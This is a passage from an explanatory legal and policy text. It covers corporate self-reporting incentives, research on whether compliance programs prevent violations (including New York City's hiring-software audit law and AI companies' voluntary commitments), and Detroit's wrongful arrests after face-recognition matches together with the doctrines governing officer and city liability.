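Arlen and Kraakman considered several remedies, including excusing companies that meet a standard of good policing and reducing the fine to offset the greater chance of discovery. They favoured mixed systems in which a company faces a high penalty by default and a much lower one if it has monitored, reported and cooperated. Even a company that does everything right remains partly liable, so that it bears the cost of the harm its business causes. Chapter Eight has the same general structure.

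In *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2012), Arlen argued that the rewards in Chapter Eight are too small to make self-policing worthwhile, especially for large companies. Suppose the benefits company in the invented example has found and stopped the fraud, and only reviewers were involved. Reporting it costs at least $10.5 million, including restitution. If the company stays silent, is caught and then cooperates, it pays at least $16 million. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if the chance of being caught is above about 66 per cent. If the division head had tolerated the fraud and the company did not qualify for program credit, the amounts would be $20 million and $26 million, and the threshold would rise to about 77 per cent. At the top of each range, the thresholds fall to 55 and 71 per cent.

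One reply is that the guidelines aim to punish companies according to their blame as well as to create incentives. A company whose division head tolerated fraud is more culpable than one deceived by its reviewers, and a discount large enough to make it confess might be larger than it deserves. The Commission also softened its rules in 2010 by creating the exception that lets some companies keep program credit despite a senior person's involvement.

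The Justice Department's policy addresses more of Arlen's criticism. When the division head was involved, a discount of 50 to 75 per cent on the fine reduces the cost of reporting from $20 million to between $12.5 million and $15 million. If a company that stayed silent would still pay $26 million, the threshold falls to between 48 and 58 per cent. But prosecutors can also discount the fines of companies that cooperate only after being caught. A 50 per cent discount, the most the 2025 policy allowed for late cooperation, would reduce the cost of silence to $18 million and raise the threshold back to between 69 and 83 per cent. Discounts for late cooperation therefore weaken the incentive to report early.

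These calculations leave out the consequences of a conviction, which for a government contractor may include losing the right to bid for federal work. Avoiding that could be worth more to the benefits company than any reduction in its fine, so the promise not to prosecute is probably the strongest incentive in the policy. But the promise is less secure than a sentencing rule, because the Department can change its policy at any time and did so in both 2025 and 2026.

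Other critics think the rewards are already too generous. Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that companies can adopt programs that look good to courts and regulators without changing how employees behave. If she is right, larger discounts would mostly reward paperwork. The case for Arlen's proposal therefore depends partly on whether programs prevent violations and whether outsiders can recognize the ones that do.

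William Laufer's *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (1999) raised a different objection, that rewarding companies for compliance programs can shift the risk of punishment from the companies and their senior managers to employees lower down. AI-assisted work makes this easier, because the records usually show which reviewer approved a decision, while the pressure to approve it may have come from a billing target that nobody linked to the fraud. The benefits company could hand over the reviewers' names within days. Whether prosecutors ever reached the people who set the target would depend on how seriously they took the requirements to analyze root causes and discipline supervisors.

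## Do compliance programs prevent violations? The research

Companies that break the law often present their compliance programs as evidence that the failure was a one-off error. Butler Snow and Gordon Rees both pointed to the AI policies they had adopted in 2023, and the US sentencing guidelines lower an organization's culpability score if it had an effective program. A program is weaker evidence of a one-off error if badly run organizations often have one too.

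Suppose 95 per cent of well-run companies have a written AI policy, but so do 90 per cent of badly run ones. If a company seems equally likely to be either, learning that it has a policy raises the probability that it is well run from 50 to only 51 per cent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90)). Now suppose 60 per cent of well-run companies regularly recheck a random sample of finished work, compared with 10 per cent of badly run ones. Learning that a company does this raises the probability from 50 to 86 per cent. These figures are invented, but studies of real programs, mostly in older fields such as workplace safety and employment discrimination, give some idea of which features are worth more than a written policy.

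### Cosmetic compliance and the judges who accept it

Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance* (2003) covers many areas of US law besides sentencing. Environmental, tort, employment, corporate, securities and health care law all reduce or remove an organization's liability if it can show "effective" internal compliance structures. Krawiec found little evidence that these structures reduce misconduct and a growing body of evidence that they do not. In her view, they may be largely window-dressing. If so, companies face less liability for their violations while spending money on programs that prevent few of them.

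Companies can get a legal benefit from cosmetic programs because a court can confirm in minutes that a code of conduct exists, whereas finding out whether it changed anyone's behaviour takes data and time. A company that wants only that benefit will therefore pay for the visible parts. But some programs may work even if the average effect is weak. A study that records only whether each company has a code will mix serious programs with empty ones, and it may find no effect even if the serious ones work.

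The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, describe a process they call legal endogeneity, in which the organizations that a law regulates end up shaping what counts as obeying it. Employers adopt grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. Managers come to see these as signs of compliance with discrimination law, and eventually judges do too. In a representative sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, judges became more likely over time to defer to these structures.

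In a later analysis of the same data, Krieger, Best and Edelman found that employers were much more likely to win when judges inferred from these structures that no discrimination had occurred, without examining how the structures worked. The pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, so hostility to employees is an unlikely explanation. Still, the correlation does not show that deference decided the cases, because a judge who already thinks the employer should win has a reason to mention its grievance procedure, and some of those procedures may have worked well.

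In a harassment case, a deferential judge might note that the employer had a complaints procedure and that the employee never used it. A more demanding judge would ask how many complaints the employer received, how many it upheld, and what happened to the people who made them. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Manasco had some evidence of how the firm's policies worked in practice, from the outside review of Butler Snow's citations.

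### Which measures changed outcomes

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared the parts of diversity programs. It used federal data on the workforces of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002, and data on when each employer introduced various diversity measures, to examine whether the share of white women, black women and black men in management rose after each measure.

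Measures that made someone responsible for results, such as affirmative action plans, diversity committees and full-time diversity staff, worked best. Mentoring and networking programs, which aim to reduce the isolation of women and minority workers, had modest effects. Diversity training and diversity ratings in managers' evaluations, which aim to reduce managers' bias, had the least effect. Training and the other measures worked better at employers that had also made someone responsible for results. One plausible reason is that a committee or a diversity manager can notice when a department ignores a new procedure and ask why.

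Employers chose their own measures, so some of the improvement may have come from a new chief executive who cared about diversity and would have promoted more women anyway. The outcome measured was also the make-up of management, not the number of violations. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that training records reveal much about a program, and to ask who was responsible for it and what that person had the power to do.

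Stronger evidence about cause and effect comes from workplace safety, where a regulator chose some workplaces at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar, eligible ones that the regulator had not picked. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

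The study tested government inspections, so it does not show that a company's own program would work as well. Its results show that an outsider can find and fix hazards that had persisted in a workplace, which implies that many internal programs had not removed them. Inspections may also have led employers to report injuries more fully, in which case the true fall was larger than 9 per cent.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when those that had promised to police themselves went on to improve. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it. This is a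 problem for any rule that gives credit for new promises, because those facilities most need to reform.

*What Works?*, a meta-analysis by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), is broader but less certain. It combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of corporate crime and sorted the measures into law, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (such as inspections) and combinations of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and the result varied with the type of study and how researchers measured the effect. Combinations of measures had more consistent effects. The evaluation organization 3ie has low confidence in the review, and the reviewers themselves complain that researchers define "corporate crime" inconsistently. The review is therefore weak support for any particular policy, but like the California and Clean Air Act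 studies, it suggests that outside checks matter more than the severity of the penalty on paper.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Few people check whether employers comply. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no limit on how biased the results may be.

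For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and candidate notices about five months after the law took effect. Eighteen employers (5 per cent) had posted an audit and 13 (3 per cent) a notice. The others may still have complied with the law, since some may not have used a tool the law covered, and others may have sent the notice by email or put the audit somewhere hard to find.

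The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies to it. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is violating the law or is not covered by it.

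Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. At the maximum rate, one violation a day for a year costs $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit with bad results might help someone bring one. An employer could conclude that not publishing was the cheaper risk, particularly if it expected nobody to ask.

The audits that employers did publish are hard to rely on. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

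The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign, but not proof, of discrimination. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. Suppose the example had 50 more applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27 per cent, and their ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool advanced all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.2. A reported ratio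 of 0.8 is therefore consistent with either serious bias against women or an advantage for them.

On this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. The second figure is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it.

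The audits had other defects. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Some auditors used test data instead of real applications, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

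### What the state comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of this enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called it "ineffective". When his auditors made test complaints about hiring tools by phone to the city's 311 information line, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

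The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The 32 names came from lists of companies with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The sample therefore included only employers that had already done at least part of what the law required and left out those that had published nothing.

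The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts such bias audits and so has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement. However, their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

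Enforcement may soon change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that since Sam Levine became commissioner early in 2026, the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and has made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities. If many more violations are found in 2027, the increase will partly reflect the department's greater capacity to find them, and employers' conduct may not have worsened.

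A published audit shows a court that an employer took part in the required procedure, but it is weak evidence of whether the tool treated applicants fairly. An audit using nearly complete data on the employer's own recent applicants would be much better evidence, especially if the employer had changed the tool after a bad result.

### What AI companies disclosed about their promises

In 2023, 15 AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched documents published by the end of 2024 for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each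 indicator.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, 13 per cent. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. High scores can also mislead. Most companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned a child-protection point for working with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Two researchers scored each company separately and disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, often because the commitments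 were vague, then settled them with their co-authors.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only Google and Inflection published evidence of a trust and safety team with adequate resources or the authority to act. The study of corporate diversity measures suggests that assigning this kind of responsibility makes the rest of a program effective, but it was among the measures that AI companies documented least. By the end of 2024, then, signing the commitments was poor evidence of how a developer ran its work.

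### How a better program can produce more reports

The number of known incidents depends on how many violations occur and what share of them are detected, so a low number does not by itself show that a program works. In the invented example below, a company improves both its prevention and its monitoring.

| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in a year | 100 | 60 |
| Share detected | 20% | 70% |
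| Reports | 20 | 42 |
| Violations nobody detects | 80 | 18 |

The new program prevents 40 violations a year, yet the number of reports more than doubles. A regulator who saw only the reports would conclude that the company had become worse. With 60 violations, reports exceed the old total of 20 if the company detects more than a third of them. A company that expects punishment for each report could reduce the number most cheaply by monitoring less, an incentive Arlen and Kraakman warned about. Comparisons between developers have the same problem. A developer that searches its logs and publishes its agents' misbehaviour, as OpenAI has done, may list more incidents than a competitor that never looks.

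To compare the two programs fairly, the regulator needs to estimate the detection rate. A second team can independently check a random sample of the same work. Suppose the company's monitoring finds 42 violations and the second team finds 30, including 21 that the company had already found. The company caught 21 of the second team's 30, so its estimated detection rate is 70 per cent and the estimated total is 42 ÷ 0.70, or 60 violations. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. If both teams tend to miss the same violations, this method overestimates the company's detection rate. The company can also plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewers catch. The insurance company with the hurried clerk could add letters with wrong deadlines to the pile, as long as it removed them before posting.

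The comptroller's second look at New York's 32 companies was a rough version of the independent check. If all 17 potential problems were real and included the one the city had found, the city had detected about 6 per cent of them. The test calls suggest that complaints are no better a measure. If real callers had the same results as the auditors, three telephone complaints failed to reach the department for each one that did. The department's statement that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

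A company with a long list of incidents is still responsible for them. Each of the 42 reports gives it notice, and a company that detects most of its violations and corrects none of them is more blameworthy than one that never knew. The important question is whether the same kind of violation keeps happening after the company has learned of it. A fall from 42 reports to 15 would be good news if the detection rate had stayed near 70 per cent, since the estimated total would have dropped from 60 to about 21. If the company had cut its monitoring in the same year, the fall might only show that it was detecting fewer of its violations.

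### What to look for in a program

The evidence supports treating some common features of compliance programs as weak signs of a sound process and asking for others in their place.

| Part of the program | Weak evidence that it works | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and training | A written policy and attendance records | Records of how staff did the work, and of what happened to those who broke the rules |
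| Responsibility | A committee that can only advise | A named person with the authority and time to stop or change the work |
| Checking | An audit that the company designed and chose to publish | Repeated checks by outsiders, on samples the company did not choose |
| Incidents | A low count | A falling estimate of all violations, with a known detection rate |
| Correction | A promise of more training | A change to the process, after which the same error becomes rarer |

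The support for these rows varies. Outside inspection has the best support, because the California regulator chose workplaces at random. The case for making a named person responsible rests on one large study of diversity measures, and its findings may not fully apply to AI systems that make thousands of decisions a day. The row on incidents follows from arithmetic, so it holds in any field. The other two are mostly common sense, backed by studies in which formal structures alone achieved little.

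Good evidence about a program may not apply to the part of the organization where the failure happened. Uber's record of dismissing drivers for using their phones would count in its favour as the better kind of evidence in the table, but its checks apparently never covered Rafaela Vasquez. A company that wants to call a failure a one-off error should be able to show that its checks covered the person, the team and the AI system involved, and to say how often those checks had caught the same kind of error before.

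## Wrongful arrests after face recognition in Detroit: the officer or the department

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in February 2023 after a face recognition match led them to her. A second analyst had reviewed the match, a manager had confirmed it, and the victim had picked her photo out of a line-up, but she was innocent. Three years earlier, the same police force had arrested Robert Williams, who was also innocent, after a similar search. Both sued. American law has special rules for such claims, one set for police officers and another for cities, and carelessness alone is not enough to make either pay.

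### From a match to a warrant

Face recognition software compares an image of an unknown person with a database of photos and returns those that look most like it. In October 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a blurry still from the store's camera through the software, which returned the photo from Williams's expired driving licence.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) later represented Williams, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that Detective Donald Bussa took no statements from people who had been in the store and collected no fingerprints or DNA. He showed six photos, including Williams's current licence photo, to a security consultant for the store. She knew the thief only from the video, and she picked Williams. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Bussa then misled the magistrate by leaving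 facts out of his warrant application. Police arrested Williams at home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. At the time of the theft, he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) gives a fuller record of Woodruff's arrest. LaShauntia Oliver, the officer in charge of the case, had gas station video of a woman returning the victim's stolen phone. A search with stills from the video produced 73 candidates, and an investigator, Nathan Howell, narrowed them to Woodruff. Another detective prepared the line-up, using an eight-year-old mug shot of her. After the victim chose that photo, Oliver wrote the warrant request, a police captain approved it, a prosecutor authorized it and a magistrate signed the warrant.

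Oliver had information that pointed away from Woodruff. Woodruff's criminal record listed a tattoo on her upper right arm, and Oliver had seen none on the woman in the video, but Oliver's warrant request omitted this. A man whom police caught driving the stolen car had also identified the woman in the video as his Facebook friend "Trinidad". Nobody went to see Woodruff before seeking the warrant. A visit would have shown that she was eight months pregnant, which the woman in the video was not.

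Oliver realized the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody. She told her superior, tried to reach the prosecutor and told the magistrate, but Woodruff was not released until that evening. Woodruff then went to hospital with contractions. Two days after the arrest, Oliver requested a search warrant for Woodruff's phone records, again without mentioning the tattoo or the pregnancy. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March.

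### What the software got wrong, and what people did with it

Police were looking for one woman, so almost all of the 73 candidates had to be wrong even if the software worked as designed. If the database contained only Michigan arrest photos, as the ACLU believed, and the woman had never been arrested there, all 73 were wrong. The image was also poor, and a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline. Judge Judith Levy, who decided Woodruff's case, also cited research showing higher rates of false matches for people of colour, women and young people. Woodruff and Williams are both Black.

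Howell himself chose one of the 73 candidates, and Levy found no evidence of how he made that choice. The line-up then gave his choice more credibility than it deserved. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls this method "a rigged lineup" because it includes someone a computer selected for looking like the culprit.

An invented example shows how much lookalikes can weaken line-up evidence. Suppose police have 100 leads from face recognition, 20 of them correct, and hold a line-up for each. If witnesses pick the culprit in 60 per cent of the line-ups that include the culprit, they make 12 correct identifications. In an ordinary line-up, witnesses might pick an innocent suspect 5 per cent of the time, so the 80 wrong leads would produce 4 false identifications, and 75 per cent of all identifications (12 of 16) would be correct. If witnesses instead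 pick innocent suspects 30 per cent of the time because the software found lookalikes, they make 24 false identifications, and only 33 per cent of all identifications (12 of 36) are correct.

The line-up still raises the chance that the lead is correct from 20 to 33 per cent. Probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, does not require guilt to be more likely than not, so a court might accept 33 per cent. A police force that wants to avoid arresting two innocent people for every guilty one therefore needs a stricter rule than the constitutional minimum.

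At least eight people, including Oliver and the magistrate, were involved in Woodruff's case between the search and the warrant. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that in 2023 the city's police leaders defended the software and harshly criticized the detective, but also changed the procedure. Another Detroit detective would probably have requested the warrant too, so Oliver passes the substitution test on that point. The tattoo is a better reason to blame Oliver personally, because she had reviewed the record that listed it.

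### When a city has to pay

Most lawsuits of this kind rely on Section 1983, a federal statute from 1871 that lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that people can also sue cities under the statute, but that a city is not liable merely because its employee violated someone's rights. The claimant must prove that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. This policy or custom can be a written rule, a decision by an official with final authority, or a practice so widespread and settled that it amounts to a rule. In *Monell*, New York City agencies had an explicit policy of forcing pregnant employees to take unpaid leave before they medically needed it.

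Claimants often argue that a city failed to train its officers, because no city has a written policy of arresting innocent people. *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989) allows this argument only if the failure shows deliberate indifference to people's rights. The city must have done nothing even though it knew, or it was obvious, that its training was likely to lead to violations. It is not enough to prove that one officer was badly trained or that better training would have prevented the harm. The Court gave the example of a city that arms its police, which obviously needs to teach them when they may shoot at a fleeing suspect.

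*Connick v. Thompson* (2011) shows how hard this is to prove from one incident. John Thompson spent 18 years in a Louisiana prison, 14 of them on death row, after prosecutors withheld a laboratory report giving a robber's blood type, which turned out to be different from his. A jury awarded him $14 million against the district attorney's office for failing to train its prosecutors. The Supreme Court overturned the award five to four, holding that a claimant ordinarily must show a pattern of similar earlier violations, because without one the people in charge have not had notice that their training is inadequate.

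In the ten years before Thompson's trial, Louisiana courts had overturned four convictions because the same office had withheld evidence. The majority did not count them because none involved scientific evidence, such as blood or a laboratory report. Violations after the trial could not count either, since they could not have warned anyone beforehand. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that this was hardly an isolated lapse because at least five prosecutors had taken part in withholding evidence from Thompson.

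The timing rule matters a great deal in Detroit because only one case is now known from before Williams's arrest in January 2020. Police had arrested Michael Oliver (not the officer in Woodruff's case) in 2019. One arrest is weak evidence of a pattern, but Williams's lawyers also had documents and testimony from the lawsuit. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, these exposed "systemic and comprehensive failures" in how the department used face recognition and trained detectives. The case settled before a jury could decide whether those failures amounted to deliberate indifference.

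Woodruff was in a stronger position to prove notice. Fortune (2023) reported that hers was the third known allegation of this kind against Detroit police, and that the two men who made the earlier ones had already sued. Those two allegations were still unproven and fewer than the four court rulings in *Connick*, but they were much more similar to the new violation. In Detroit's favour, the department had introduced a second reviewer for matches, which is some evidence that it was not indifferent. No court weighed these points. In November 2024 the city left the case under an order both sides had agreed to, and Woodruff continued against Officer Oliver alone.

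### Why the officer did not have to pay either

An officer sued under Section 1983 can claim qualified immunity, but a city cannot. This immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time, which usually requires an earlier case with facts similar enough to give the officer fair warning.

Levy called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons" but ruled for Oliver on August 5, 2025, mainly because Woodruff had not shown that the arrest was unlawful. A valid warrant normally defeats a claim of false arrest, so Woodruff had to prove that Oliver had made false statements or left out important facts, deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. Levy thought that the tattoo might have been too small to see or might have faded, and that leaving it out "may have been negligent" but no worse. Oliver also had no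 duty to investigate further when she did not know of evidence that clearly exonerated Woodruff.

Levy did not decide whether a face match had tainted the line-up. In a brief supporting Woodruff, the ACLU had argued that it had, but Woodruff's own lawyer told the judge he was not adopting that argument. Levy added in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity even if the argument had succeeded, because nobody had found an earlier case that would have warned her. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal and that he and the city had failed to settle before the ruling.

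The defendants in Michael Oliver's lawsuit used both rules. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, the detective argued that he had violated no clearly established right, while the city argued that Oliver had not proved a custom or policy. If both arguments had succeeded, Oliver would have had nobody left to sue under Section 1983, even if the arrest had violated his rights. The defendants withdrew their motion in March 2024 and settled that year.

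The federal appeals court that covers Michigan has widened this gap. In *Arrington-Bey v. City of Bedford Heights* (2017), it held that a city's poor training cannot amount to deliberate indifference to a right that courts have not yet clearly established. The lack of clear precedent that protects an officer can therefore protect the city too. This is hardest on the first people harmed by a new technology, because no earlier court has considered facts like theirs.

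The main argument for qualified immunity is that it would be unfair to make officers pay damages for breaking a rule that no court had announced. This argument is strongest for decisions made in seconds and weaker for a warrant request, which an officer writes at a desk and can postpone. Courts may also grant immunity without deciding whether the conduct was unconstitutional, which leaves the next officer without a warning too.

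Officers also rarely need immunity to protect their savings, because the city usually pays when they lose. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that governments paid about 99.98 per cent of the money that people recovered in civil rights cases against police. The result is much the same as under vicarious liability, and nobody has to prove that the department was at fault.

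### What Detroit agreed to change

Williams's settlement did more to change how Detroit's police work than a damages award would have. The city paid him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) but did not admit liability. The new police rules in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) would have stopped both arrests at more than one point.

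| Step | Williams | Woodruff | Detroit's rule since the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | For a shoplifter | For a suspect in a carjacking | Only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or serious home invasion |
| Line-up witness | A consultant who had seen only the video | The victim | Only someone who saw the suspect in person |
| Reason for the line-up | The face match | The face match | Independent, reliable evidence against the suspect |
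| Officer present | Bussa arranged the line-up | The officer leading the case attended | An officer who does not know which person is the suspect |
| Warrant | Match and line-up | Match and line-up | Further independent evidence, and written approval from two commanders |

Some of the rules address weaknesses that a detective could easily overlook. The report on each match must state how many other photos of the same person were in the database. If there were five and the software selected only one, the match is less convincing. Prosecutors must receive this report whenever they bring charges, so defence lawyers may see it too. Another rule bars the matched photo from the line-up, but that would not have helped Woodruff, whose line-up already used a different photo.

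Officers who use face recognition must learn about its risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and all officers must receive training on the new rules. The department also had to audit, within 180 days, every arrest and warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. Where it found no independent evidence, it had to notify the prosecutor. Such an audit can help people who may have been wrongly convicted. It also gives the department notice of any pattern it uncovers, so if it found a dozen unsupported arrests, the city would have difficulty arguing against a later claim that it had not known of a pattern.

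Before the settlement, police forces had relied mostly on written warnings that a match is only a lead. The ACLU of Maryland noted that police had received such a warning in most of the known wrongful arrests. Detroit's new rules are more promising because even a detective who ignores them needs two commanders to sign a form listing the other evidence. The rules could still fail if commanders sign without reading, as some law firm partners did in the citation cases.

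### Arrests and rulings since 2025

In June 2026, the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* reported that US police were known to have wrongly arrested 15 people after false face recognition matches. The true number is probably higher, because suspects do not always learn that police used the technology. In an Ohio murder case, police did not disclose their use of it when they applied for a search warrant, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology*.

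The known cases are also spread across many police forces. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists arrests in 2025 in New York City, Tennessee and Orlando. Detroit is unusual in having three. Under *Connick*, a city with only one known case can argue that it had no warning, even if police elsewhere had made the same mistake a dozen times.

The most important recent ruling came from Kentucky in November 2026. Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, had allegedly identified Alain Vizcay Osorio as a check fraud suspect from a face match alone. Osorio later showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and denied Kilmer qualified immunity at that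 stage. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

Osorio's case differs from Woodruff's because, by his account, no witness had picked him out, and because Meredith was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue. But Kentucky and Michigan are in the same federal circuit, and Levy noted in the order that rulings by courts within the circuit can help establish a right. A Detroit officer who relied on a match alone after November 2026 would find it harder to claim a lack of warning. An officer who also held a line-up might still succeed with that claim. In June 2026 another Detroit-area detective won a case that concerned his handling of a line-up and did not involve face recognition, because he had violated no clearly established law, according to Law360's *Mich. Judge Tosses Exonerated Man's Civil Rights Suit* (2026).

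According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's policy already forbade officers to treat a match as an identification. That strengthens the case against Kilmer and weakens any case against the city, because the city could say he broke its rules. The situation in Reno, Nevada, is almost the reverse. The officer who arrested Jason Killinger there in 2023 took full responsibility and testified that the arrest should never have happened, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Killinger's lawyer says that Reno officers regularly made such arrests and that the city failed to train them. If she can prove this, the officer's admission will not excuse the city. Burt (2026) reported in October that training had become the main issue, in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

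Other claimants are suing officers and cities together. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained a warrant for her arrest. She is seeking $10 million from Fargo and a detective, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). In Florida, Robert Dillon is suing two officers, the city of Jacksonville Beach and the sheriff of Jacksonville over a false match in a child-luring case. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) asks for a permanent court order and a ruling that the police acted unlawfully.

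### Suing a police department over a pattern

Such orders are hard for an individual to win. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked could not obtain an order restricting chokeholds unless he showed that police were likely to choke him again. A court might likewise have required Williams to show that he was likely to be falsely matched again. He secured new rules for Detroit because the city agreed to them.

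The federal government does not face this obstacle. In 1994, after Los Angeles officers beat Rodney King, Congress passed what is now 34 U.S.C. § 12601. It forbids police departments to engage in a pattern or practice of violating people's rights, meaning violations that are routine rather than isolated. The Justice Department can sue for a court order that changes how the police work, but not for damages. Private individuals cannot sue under the statute.

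Justice Department investigators read policies, arrest reports and complaint files, watch body camera footage, interview officers and residents, and accompany patrols. They look for repeated violations, sometimes using statistics, and for the failures of training, supervision and discipline that allowed them to continue. An investigation of face recognition could start with the question in Detroit's audit of how many arrests had no independent evidence behind them. Many investigations end in a consent decree, a reform agreement that a judge enforces, usually with an independent monitor.

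Detroit had already accepted two consent decrees in 2003, after the Justice Department accused its police of, among other things, arresting people without probable cause. A judge ended most of the oversight in 2014, and the police log of face recognition requests begins less than three years later. The decrees may have achieved other things, but they did not stop detectives from using face recognition to make arrests on weak evidence.

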